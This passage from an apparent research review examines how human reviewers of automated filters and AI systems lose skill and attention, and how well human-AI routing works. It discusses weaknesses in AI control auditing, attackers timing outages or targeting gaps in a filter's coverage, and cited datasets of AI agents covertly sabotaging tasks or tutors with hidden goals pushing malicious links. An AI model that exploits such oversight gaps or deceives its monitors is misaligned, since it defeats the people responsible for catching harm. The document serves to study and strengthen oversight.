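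Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. A quiet shift counts towards the minimum but gives no experience of handling a failure, so the yearly exercises provide some of that practice.

An organisation that uses automated checks could copy this structure. Reviewers would check a minimum number of cases and take regular tests without the machine, and work under supervision if they fell below the standard. Gan and Gan recommend basing the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs rather than on hours. A reviewer can spend many hours approving harmless cases without getting better at recognising harmful ones.

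People can sometimes practise unaided checking during their normal work. When radiologists record a judgement before seeing the machine's marks, each case gives them some practice and the machine's result gives them feedback. This is weaker practice than working alone, because people who expect the machine's marks look at less of the image. Reviewers who check cases selected by a filter get even narrower practice, since they rarely see the cases the filter handles itself.

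Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that no established solution to deskilling exists yet.

### Alternatives to a human reserve

A better checker can reduce total misses even if it leaves people less skilled. In the simulation, the organisation with the most informative checker misses 41% of errors during outages, compared with 23% for the one with the least informative, but over the whole period it misses 8.8%, compared with 15.0%. If the miss rates in each condition stayed the same, outages would have to take up about 40% of the time before the better checker led to more misses overall.

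Colonoscopy trials also favour using AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of this difference may arise because exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at working without it. Zhou points out that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before. Her hospital found no significant benefit from AI in routine use.

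An average is misleading when errors cluster in outages. A software change, for example, might disable the checker and introduce new faults at the same time. An attacker could also wait for an outage, at the start of which the organisation with the best checker would miss 78.5% of errors. This matters for AI control, an approach to safety in which a trusted model selects some of an untrusted model's outputs for people to audit. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) assume that an audit always reveals an attack, but Gan and Gan observe that such a system becomes less safe if auditors lose skill, even when its monitor and the number of audits stay the same.

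When a machine fails, the organisation may be able to stop work instead of relying on people. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. A coding agent can usually wait until its classifier is working again, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. A second automated check can also take over, provided that it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. These alternatives become more attractive as the standard that staff must meet rises. To detect 99% of attacks during an outage, with 5% false alarms, staff would need more than six times the skill that the simulated organisation with the intermediate checker keeps.

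People can also catch more errors during an outage by accepting more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the best checker, and from 50.0% to 78.9% for the one with the intermediate checker. However, staff then stop 200 of every 1,000 harmless cases instead of 50, which may be acceptable for a day but not for a month.

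Keeping human checkers in reserve also makes sense only if people can do the job well after practice. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so preserving their current ability would achieve little. They would first need better training or clearer prompts.

Where people can do the job, maintaining their ability need not cancel out the savings from a better machine. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring that people be able to detect at least 50% of errors whenever an outage begins. With the best checker, this requirement raises the organisation's total cost of maintenance and missed errors by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 per period in the model's units. That is still well below the cost of 1.20 with the intermediate checker.

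## Does a filter weaken attention to what it leaves for people?

Attention can change within an afternoon, while skill takes months or years to fade. A filter's effect on attention depends partly on which cases it sends to people. In the earlier example, 1% of the 10,000 cases are harmful, compared with 15% of the 585 that the filter flags and 0.1% of the 9,415 that it passes.

So the same filter can make harmful cases fifteen times as common for reviewers, or nearly ten times rarer. Medicine has both kinds of queue. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, cancer might be present in 0.5% of breast screening images, but is much more common in images that reach a radiologist because a first reading looked suspicious. When an engineer reads finished code after auto mode has run overnight, harmful cases are rarer because the classifier has already removed most of the actions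 it could recognise as dangerous.

Improving the filter hardly changes the proportion of harmful cases in the flagged queue but makes them much rarer in the passed queue. If the filter caught 99% of harmful cases instead of 90%, the proportion of flagged cases that are harmful would rise only from 15% to 17%, but just one in about 9,400 passed cases would be harmful.

### People miss more when targets are rare

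Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 by having volunteers search for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. Kunar reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Kunar attributes much of this to two changes. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and eye tracking shows that they are more likely to finish without ever looking at the target. They also need more evidence before they report one. Some misses come from pressing the "nothing there" button out of habit, but the effect remains when experimenters remove those errors.

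In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) describe adding 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours. The radiologists had missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic but missed only 12% in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

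The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, which would have narrowed the difference between the settings. But a false alarm in the session had no consequences, because no healthy woman had to return for tests. That alone could have made readers quicker to report a suspicion. They did raise more false alarms in the session (27%) than in the clinic (20%), although this could be due to chance.

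These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic. If the radiologists had only raised their threshold in the clinic, false alarms there should have fallen to about 10%. The calculation is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases, but it is consistent with some real loss of sensitivity as well.

Most other experiments suggest that rarity raises people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift may be overestimated, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Most of the low-prevalence conditions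 had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. Few went below 1%, so there is little evidence about a queue where one case in 1,000 is harmful.

A higher threshold also reduces false alarms. Suppose the reviewer in the example normally misses 20% of harmful cases and stops 10% of harmless ones, and then raises the threshold until misses reach 50%. If d′ stays the same, false alarms fall from 10% to 1.7%. Among the 9,415 passed cases, the reviewer misses three more harmful ones and stops about 780 fewer harmless ones. That may be worthwhile when a false alarm wastes an hour and a miss loses a day, but not when a miss could destroy a company's database.

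For people who review only flags, the effect should improve detection. In the earlier calculation, the confirm-the-flag arrangement missed 28% of harmful cases, more than a person alone, but that assumed the same human miss rate at every prevalence. With the laboratory figures, a person alone would miss 30% at 1% prevalence. If that person missed 16% of the harmful cases among the flags, the arrangement would miss the machine's 10% plus 16% of the remaining 90%, or about 24% in total. That is less than the person alone would miss, but still more than the machine alone.

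Much of this evidence comes from images, but reviewers of AI systems mostly read text. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied the problem with email and considered how an attacker might deliberately create these conditions. According to the review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, three groups sorted messages, of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious. The review concludes that attackers who rely on deception have the advantage when such attacks are infrequent.

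The effect can also reverse when people classify items one at a time instead of searching for something hidden. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people who received no feedback began to include more borderline items in a category as examples of it became rarer. A moderator who decides whether posts are threatening might therefore become stricter as real threats become rare, and raise more false alarms instead of missing more threats.

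### Long sessions and reliable machines

How long people have been watching also affects their attention. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer for occasional double jumps and noticed fewer of them as the session went on. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites this and later research as evidence that people become worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch.

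Wolfe points out that Mackworth's signals vanished if nobody noticed them, whereas in screening an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Experiments like his therefore apply most directly to someone who watches an agent work in real time. They may still be relevant to queues, since Anthropic's testers blocked fewer planted commands late in a session even though each prompt waited for an answer.

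A filter can shorten a session by reducing the number of cases. In the example, people who review flagged cases have 585 to read, but people who review the cases the filter passed still have 9,415. The second group's work takes almost as long as before and contains far fewer harmful cases.

In this field, complacency means checking an automated system too rarely and so missing its failures. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks caught fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one of them, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people working without it. Deliberately making a filter less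 reliable is therefore a poor way to restore attention.

Complacency depends on what people believe about the machine, so it can arise even if harmful cases are as common as before. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are most likely to stop looking for more evidence when a machine labels a case normal. A filter implicitly labels every case it passes as normal. Readers can also relax because they expect a machine to check their work afterwards, as in Du-Crow and colleagues' experiment.

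The rarity of targets and people's reliance on a machine can reinforce each other. Kunar describes an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which people searched for a letter T among Ls, with help from a program that sometimes marked the wrong place. Wrong marks impaired the search more when targets were rare.

A filter does not inevitably weaken people's attention to what it leaves for them. In the MASAI trial, radiologists could see the AI system's scores and still found more cancers than standard double reading did.

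### Checking less as a reasonable choice

People may also check less because there is less to find. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modelled an employer who needs a person's effort as well as a machine's advice. This employer may do better by investing less in the machine's reliability, because a person who expects the machine to be right has less reason to put effort into the decision. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar pattern among professional recruiters, who judged job applications less accurately when he gave them a better AI system.

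Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper by an independent researcher, works out how much checking is worthwhile. Let q be the share of cases with a defect and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having missed it is e^(−V/κ), so each extra minute helps less than the one before. A defect costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if nobody does. The reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost should spend

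V = κ × ln(q / q†) minutes per case, where q† = κ / (c − R).

If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find a defect, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that gets through, so q† is about 0.85%. For the three queues above, the formula gives recommended checking times of about 14 minutes for each flagged case, 50 seconds for each case if there is no filter, and zero for cases that the filter passed.

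As long as checking is worthwhile, the share of cases that still contain a defect after review stays at q†, whatever the initial share q. If a filter halves the number of defects, the reviewer spends less time and misses twice the share of those that remain, so the filter's only benefit is saved time. A better filter reduces the number of missed defects only when q falls below q†.

The formula gives a good result for the organisation only if reviewers weigh the full loss from a miss. A reviewer who feels a tenth of that loss, 60 minutes instead of 600, has a q† of 10%. They would spend about two minutes on a flagged case and check nothing at 1% prevalence.

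Reviewers also need to know how often the machine is wrong. If they think defects are ten times rarer than they are, up to ten times as many get through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs drafted by another model. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was a single AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave.

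### Code review after a company added AI reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about people at work. It covers 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged within a year.

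| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from somewhat over half to roughly 70%. But the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. This heavier workload could also explain the rise, so the rise alone doesn't show that people stopped looking because a machine had already looked.

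The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a limit on people's time than a loss of interest, though the AI reviews may have made quick approval feel safer. The study can't separate these explanations, because the workload and the AI reviews increased together. Near the end of the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically, and this policy caused part of the fall in human review.

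A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have studied it and found nothing to add, perhaps because the AI system had already raised the obvious points. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written received slightly more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

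The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss hidden defects, security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study provides good evidence that human review became thinner, but much weaker evidence about why or how much harm it did.

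### When lost attention outweighs the filter's gain

Even a large loss of attention doesn't necessarily make a filter harmful. Suppose the filter blocks whatever it flags and people review everything it passes. In the example, people alone miss 20% of harmful cases and the filter alone misses 10%. If people stopped looking, the system would miss 10%, half of what people would miss without the filter.

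The danger comes from kinds of harm that the filter wasn't built to detect. Let u be the share of harm outside its coverage, m the share of the rest that it misses, and h the share of remaining harmful cases that people miss. The whole system then misses

h × [(1 − u)m + u].

With u = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the part in brackets is 0.37, so people still have to catch 37 of every 100 harmful cases. Without a filter, they would miss 20 of the 100. The filter therefore increases the total number missed if people miss more than 0.20 / 0.37, or 54%, of the harmful cases it leaves. The table shows how this break-even point depends on coverage for people who miss 20% or 30% without a filter.

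| Harm outside the filter's coverage | Harm left for people | Break-even if people alone miss 20% | Break-even if people alone miss 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | none |
| 30% | 37% | 54% | 81% |
| 50% | 55% | 36% | 55% |
| 80% | 82% | 24% | 37% |

Widening the filter's coverage gives more protection than perfecting its detection of the cases it already covers. If the filter caught every harmful case within its coverage, the break-even point would rise from 54% to 67%. Cutting the share of harm outside its coverage from 30% to 15% would raise it to 85%.

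This comparison treats all harm as equally bad. If the worst cases fall outside the filter's coverage, as they might when an attacker has studied the filter, a smaller loss of attention cancels the benefit. If people review only what the filter flags, they never see harm outside its coverage, and with u = 0.3 they miss at least 37% of the harm however attentive they are.

The filter in this example leaves 37% of the harmful cases, which reduces prevalence from 1% to about 0.4%. The human miss rate can rise by almost the same factor, from 20% to 54%, before the benefit disappears. In general, a filter does more harm than good when the miss rate rises by a larger factor than prevalence falls, which gives a simple way to compare the break-even point with the evidence on attention.

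The low-prevalence effect on its own is much weaker than that. In the 2005 experiment, a tenfold fall in prevalence, from 10% to 1%, nearly doubled the miss rate. In the mammography study, a fiftyfold fall multiplied it by 2.5. The miss rate may rise even less for cases outside the filter's coverage, because people seem to respond to how common each kind of target is. The filter doesn't remove these cases, so they stay about as common as before.

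Reviewers who follow Lijo's formula come close to the break-even point. Suppose the value of checking is such that they miss 20% of harmful cases at 1% prevalence, which requires a q† of 0.2%. After the filter reduces prevalence to 0.4%, they spend less than half as long on each case and miss 51% of the remaining harmful ones. About 19 harmful cases get through, compared with 20 without the filter, so nearly all of the filter's benefit is saved time.

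If the same reviewers wrongly believe that the filter catches 90% of all harm, they expect only 0.1% of the passed cases to be harmful. This is below q†, so they stop checking, and all 37 remaining harmful cases get through. Adding the filter has nearly doubled the harm, even though it works as designed. On these assumptions, the rarity of harmful cases is less dangerous than a mistaken belief about what the filter covers.

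### Telling reviewers what the filter does not cover

An organisation can correct that belief by telling reviewers which kinds of harm the filter doesn't look for. In the calculation, this alone reduces the number of harmful cases that get through from 37 to 19. In auto mode, for example, an agent can edit files inside the project folder without a classifier checking the edits, so a notice beside the finished code could remind the user of this.

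The support for this remedy is mostly theoretical. Lijo's AI reviewer checked more when it had accurate information about errors, but people may ignore a notice they have seen many times. A notice about the current case, such as a list of unchecked files, seems more likely to work than a general warning because it gives the reviewer something specific to do.

### Planted targets and returned cases

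Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect directly have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of an image they have not looked at, dividing the display into two halves and making people wait before they answer. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed more when targets were rare. Asking people to pick the item most like a target removed the effect, but this produces a suspect in every harmless case. The effect returned when people had to decide whether that item was actually a target.

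Short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback have worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and others tested. Only the bursts increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Wolfe reports some evidence that bursts help airport screeners too.

Becker and colleagues found that planted targets help just as much when they are scattered through a task as when they are grouped in one block. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T among Ls, with a target in 10% of them. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection in the original 250 under both arrangements, and false alarms stayed around 1% or 2%. In a later experiment, which used eye tracking and two kinds of target, planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%.

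When people had to look for both Ts and Os but the experimenters planted only one kind, they became better at finding that kind and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the targets planted most often, which may explain the difference.

Returning some of the filter's settled cases to people has a serious limitation. These cases show people the kinds of harm that the filter already catches, and might draw attention away from the kinds it cannot catch. Returning all 90 caught cases to the passed queue would also raise prevalence only to about 1%, the level without a filter. Raising it to 10% would take more than 1,000 added harmful cases, which would increase the number of cases people must review by about 11%.

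Seeded cases from outside the filter's coverage should therefore help more than returned ones, but someone has to think of them first. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples of a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of that category. Nobody has established this yet, and their experiments used simple letters.

Many countries already require airports to use a system that projects false images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and then tells the screener that the image was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. Much of the performance data is secret, which makes the system hard to evaluate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity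 over having two readers, so planting cases may not justify removing the second reader.

### Feedback and rewards

Feedback can make the problem worse when it covers ordinary cases. Caruso and colleagues found a larger threshold shift in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn to expect none. A review tool that displays praise each time someone correctly clears a harmless case could have the same effect.

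Feedback on planted targets strengthens people's attention by reminding them that targets exist. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, planted targets also helped people who received no feedback. But without feedback, people missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target they miss can't remind them that others exist. Organisations should therefore tell reviewers promptly about the planted targets they miss.

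Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same reward. Prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. In Lijo's model, a reward for catching harmful cases would work by giving the reviewer more to lose from a miss.

### Shorter shifts and grouped requests

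The evidence for shorter shifts is mostly indirect. Attention declines with time on task, and according to the review of clinical safety, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine has generally been reliable and they are juggling several tasks near the end of a shift. Shorter sessions and fewer competing tasks should help with this decline. They won't change what people expect to find, so even a rested reviewer with a nearly empty queue may still set too high a threshold for flagging a problem.

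Grouping requests reduces interruptions and makes each decision more likely to include a harmful request. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a group of ten has about a 1% chance of containing a harmful one. But the reviewer still has to read all ten to find it, and the failure of divided displays suggests that changing how much people see at once does little by itself. An "approve all" button would also let one careless click approve ten actions.

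It may be more useful to group requests by risk. A system could collect the passed cases that the filter was least sure about and present them together, along with a few seeded cases on which reviewers get immediate feedback. Harmful cases would then be more common for a short period, much like in the bursts that worked in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people remained more willing to report targets after the targets became rare. Reviewers should then check a random sample of the remaining cases, which could include some harmful ones that the filter confidently passed.

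## Do people catch what the machine misses?

Even an attentive reviewer can't stop a harmful case that looks harmless to them, so human review adds nothing when the machine has made the same mistake. A person and a machine together do better than either alone only if they make mistakes on different cases and there is a way to tell, before anyone knows the right answer, whose judgement to use on each case.

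The second condition matters because a person who takes over a case can overturn a correct verdict as well as fix a wrong one:

gain in accuracy = (wrong verdicts corrected − correct verdicts overturned) / all cases.

Suppose the machine errs on 10% of cases and the person errs on a different 10%. Letting the person decide every case corrects all the machine's errors but introduces just as many new ones, so overall accuracy stays the same. The organisation can benefit from the difference only if it can tell which cases the machine gets wrong and which the person gets wrong.

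### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in answer to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. The AI rater, a Gemini model trained for this job, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The confidence score was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict, and it was fairly well calibrated.

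The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers recruited 475 human raters online without regard to fact-checking skill. Individually, these raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings was right 80.6% of the time. Using the human majority for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict for the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the whole set.

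Both conditions held in this study. As the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy dropped steeply but people's dropped less, so people had the advantage on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. But combining people with the AI also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

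Routing still left more than half of the AI's errors unreviewed. The published percentages imply about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences people judged. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI was more confident, which nobody reviewed. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, the system would have reached only about 93.5% accuracy.

Even so, the result was better than earlier experiments would suggest. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, the combination often did worse than one of the two alone, and gains were more likely when people were better at the task than the AI. Routing can create that condition within a task where the AI is better overall, by giving people only the part they do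 better.

### What to show the people who get the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI rater could also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help. Eight saw various combinations of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw two complete arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", as in a one-round debate.

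Only the display with search results and quoted evidence, but without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved on no help. It raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, neither significantly different from no help. The table compares the evidence display with a fuller one that added the reasoning and verdicts. The last two columns apply the published percentages to the 280 sentences, as if one typical rater had judged them all.

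| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | AI errors corrected (of 111) | Correct AI verdicts overturned (of 169) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 68 | 49 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 71 | 35 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 50 | 24 |

When shown the AI's verdict, people adopted it whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, the harm from wrong verdicts cancelled most of the benefit from right ones. The evidence display kept the useful part of the AI's work, finding relevant pages, and left the conclusion to the rater. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

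The better display therefore depends on how often the AI is right about the cases people see. If these effects stayed the same size elsewhere, adding reasoning and verdicts would beat evidence alone wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. That is true of the whole set of sentences but not of the 280 that routing left to people. An organisation that tested its displays on all cases and then introduced routing could end up with the wrong one. (Jain and colleagues did find that some other displays beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, but there the AI did better alone.)

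The overall advantage of the evidence display is less certain than the pattern in the table. If no display had any effect and the nine comparisons against no help were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance almost one time in five. The evidence that verdicts mislead people when the AI is wrong is much stronger.

Raters with evidence were more accurate than raters without it, mainly because they overturned 14 fewer of the AI's correct verdicts. They corrected only about three more of its errors, perhaps because the AI had already processed all the evidence it showed them.

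Paying people to be accurate may have helped them catch errors a little more. When Jain and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy to raters working without AI assistance, the share of the AI's mistakes that raters judged correctly rose from about 61% to 67%. The difference was barely significant, and overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Raters who could see the AI's verdicts still followed wrong ones even when offered the bonus.

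### Why the benefit of evidence disappeared

The study's best result, 91.3%, came from another run of the evidence display, in which 264 people gave enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. However, people from earlier rounds could take part in this run, while the 89.3% for unassisted routing came from the first round. Some of the two-point improvement may therefore be due to practice rather than the evidence display.

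A third round supports this suspicion. By then, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, about as often as less practised raters had been with evidence. The table shows accuracy on the full set when the human majority decided those 280 sentences.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
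| --- | --- |
| The AI, as on all other sentences | 87.7% |
| First-round raters without help | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, some of them from earlier rounds | 91.3% |
| Third-round raters without help | 90.3% |
| Third-round raters with evidence | 90.5% |

In the third round, evidence no longer made a significant difference, most likely because practised raters could find and weigh it themselves. But the AI's conclusions could still mislead them. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

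The third round doesn't establish how much the evidence contributed to the 91.3%, because it collected fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less accurate. The raters who came back may also have been better from the start. But an aid that helps beginners can stop helping, or start to do harm, as the same group gains experience. An organisation that tests a display on new reviewers should test it again a few months later.

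### A smaller gain across nine datasets

Fact-checking suits people unusually well, because anyone with a search engine can look up the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Rishub Jain, who had co-led the DeepMind study, directed the work. It used 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some required specialist knowledge, logic, factual search or careful reading of long texts. Others were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The machine was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the people were 420 online workers without specialist expertise.

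Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of the routing test because the model already answered 98.3% of it correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the thresholds and tested them on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of these and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

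People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router would therefore have gained 8.9 points, more than twenty times as much as the actual router did. Any real router would gain less than that, because the 8.9 points include lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, someone who tosses a coin will be right on about half of the model's errors, and no routing rule can predict which half.

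One dataset on deception contains records of AI agents that may have sabotaged a task while appearing to do it. People and the model gave opposite answers about 60% of the time, but most of this disagreement is weak evidence that they have different skills. The model was right on only 57.8% of the test transcripts and people on 42.2%, and if they had erred independently at those rates, they would still have disagreed about 51% of the time. Answering "suspicious" every time would have been right on about 67% of the full set.

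The model's confidence failed as a guide to when to involve a person, for two reasons. On the deception tasks, it did not predict whether the model was right. The model was often confidently wrong, and a rule that refers only low-confidence answers to a person would have missed those errors. On a mixed set of 191 difficult questions, a random right answer did have higher confidence than a random wrong one about 80% of the time. But the questions the model was unsure about were mostly hard for people too, and people had no advantage on them. On the 122 low-confidence questions in the test set, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%.

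That is the main difference from the DeepMind study, where people beat the AI by nearly 11 points on the sentences where its confidence was low. The two studies' results are much closer on similar tasks. In the one dataset (of nine) made up of factual questions that people can answer by searching the web, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This 1.6-point gain matches DeepMind's gain without assistance, although it amounts to only three questions out of 180. On the 20 questions from that dataset in the low-confidence test set, the human majority was right 45% of the time and the model 30%.

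Other differences between the studies probably matter. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on separate questions, which is the fairer test. They used the model's self-reported confidence instead of agreement between repeated runs. They also gave graduate-level science questions to people without the relevant training, and experts might have corrected many more of the model's errors.

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the low-confidence questions. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. As with DeepMind's verdicts, the benefit came mostly when the model was right. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

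The other method had the model divide each question into smaller tasks, answer the easy ones and pass the doubtful ones to a person. This helped with factual questions that required several separate searches, but it got all 17 deception cases wrong. In one case, an AI tutor had tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the transcript into ten gardening questions, on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Dividing a case before people review it can therefore hide a problem they would have noticed.

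The disagreements suggest that the type of case might be a better basis for routing than confidence. In the search dataset, the 12 questions that people got right and the model got wrong all needed only one fact, while the model did better on questions that required combining several. In transcripts of AI tutors with hidden goals, people caught social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, and the model caught technical threats, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the results afterwards, and the numbers are small, so a routing rule based on them would need to be tested on new cases.

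### The overlap in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands

Anthropic's test with planted commands allows a similar check on a task closer to real oversight. The testers, who worked without the classifier, stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed. If their misses were independent of the classifier's, we would expect them to stop about 16, and the chance of stopping 6 or fewer would be below 1%.

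That probability assumes each command was a separate trial, but Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, a couple of commands that were hard for both people and the classifier could account for most of the overlap.

The table compares this result with those of the other two studies, showing how well people did without help on the cases the machine got right and on the cases it got wrong.

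| Task | People's success where the machine was right | People's success where the machine was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checking (280 doubtful sentences) | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Mixed questions (122 with low model confidence) | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Dangerous commands (1,053) | 14.6% | 5.2% |

In all three studies, people did worse on the cases the machine got wrong, so some cases were hard for both. People's success rate fell by about a seventh in fact-checking and by more than half in the other two studies. The drop in fact-checking was smaller partly because people were in effect choosing between "accurate" and "inaccurate", so a guess would be right about half the time. The last row covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often people or the classifier would have stopped harmless ones.

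The testers caught too few commands of any kind to be a useful second check, and this was a bigger problem than the overlap. Even if they had erred independently of the classifier, they would have stopped only 16 of its misses, reducing the miss rate from 11.0% to 9.5%, but the overlap removed most of that gain.

### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that routing isn't guaranteed to work even when the human and the machine both have perfectly calibrated confidence.

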